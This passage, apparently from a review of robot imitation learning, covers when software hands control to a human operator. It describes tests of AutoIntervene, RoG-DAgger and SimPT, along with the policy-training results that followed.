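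Tang and Zhi tested the switching between robot and operator by moving a box 5 cm as the robot prepared to open its lid. AutoIntervene correctly called the operator and returned control in all ten trials, and it interrupted none of ten normal runs. A version of LazyDAgger caught 40% of the failures and interrupted 80% of the normal runs. It never returned control correctly, because the policy and operator continued to disagree during the recovery.

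The test used a single disturbance on a single task, and it counted a takeover as correct at any point from when the box moved until three seconds after the robot missed its grasp. It therefore shows that AutoIntervene can detect this problem, but not whether it takes over early or late.

In a further test, the researchers lowered an object so that the robot kept missing it, although the camera image looked much the same. The software called for help in every run when it tracked the robot's position in the task, but in only 30% of runs when it didn't. Software may therefore need to check for a lack of progress, as people do, because a stalled robot can look normal.

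With AutoIntervene, the operator still has to perform the recovery, although the controls are already aligned with the robot, as in *RoboCopilot*.

### Waiting until recovery is in doubt

Software can also be designed to wait. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a study of simulated driving, the software triggers takeovers according to whether the situation is still solvable. It performed better than a system that triggered takeovers more readily and collected about three times as many samples. Giving that system RoG-DAgger's expert didn't help, as its driving score was 86.8, compared with 87.6 with its original expert. The researchers suspect that frequent, premature takeovers kept the car out of the dangerous states where better guidance would have been most useful. This fits the case for late takeover, but they did not test the explanation by changing timing alone.

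In simulation, software can choose the takeover point after a run has failed. *SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to divide each task into stages, with checks for whether a stage is complete or progress has been lost. To lift a pot, for example, both arms must reach their handles, grip them and then lift. If the right gripper slips off, the right arm returns to the reaching stage while the left arm keeps its progress.

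As the policy runs, the simulator saves the latest state from each stage. If the run fails, a scripted expert tries to finish the task from the most advanced stage reached. If that doesn't work, the expert tries from an earlier stage and, if necessary, from the beginning.

The researchers compared this with saving a state every 50 steps and trying the latest one first, which finds the last recoverable state to within 50 steps. Using task stages cut the number of recovery attempts from 3,781 to 945 and let the expert rescue 98.9% of failed runs, up from 93.4%. It probably saved time by skipping states in which the robot had already lost its grip or moved away from the object.

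Easier rescues didn't always produce better policies. HG-DAgger's success rate rose from 80.2% to 82.1%, which could be chance. RECAP, which learns from estimates of future success, improved from 66.6% to 76.5%. FlowPRO, which learns by comparing failed and corrected actions, fell from 76.1% to 71.9%. The two sets of data came from separate runs, so they differed in more than their takeover points.

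SimPT collects data in simulation without a human, but it relies on exact object positions and the ability to restore a failed scene. To train a real robot to plug in an Ethernet cable, Wang, Ye and colleagues used 802 runs with human takeovers, in which operators had to correct the robot as it moved.
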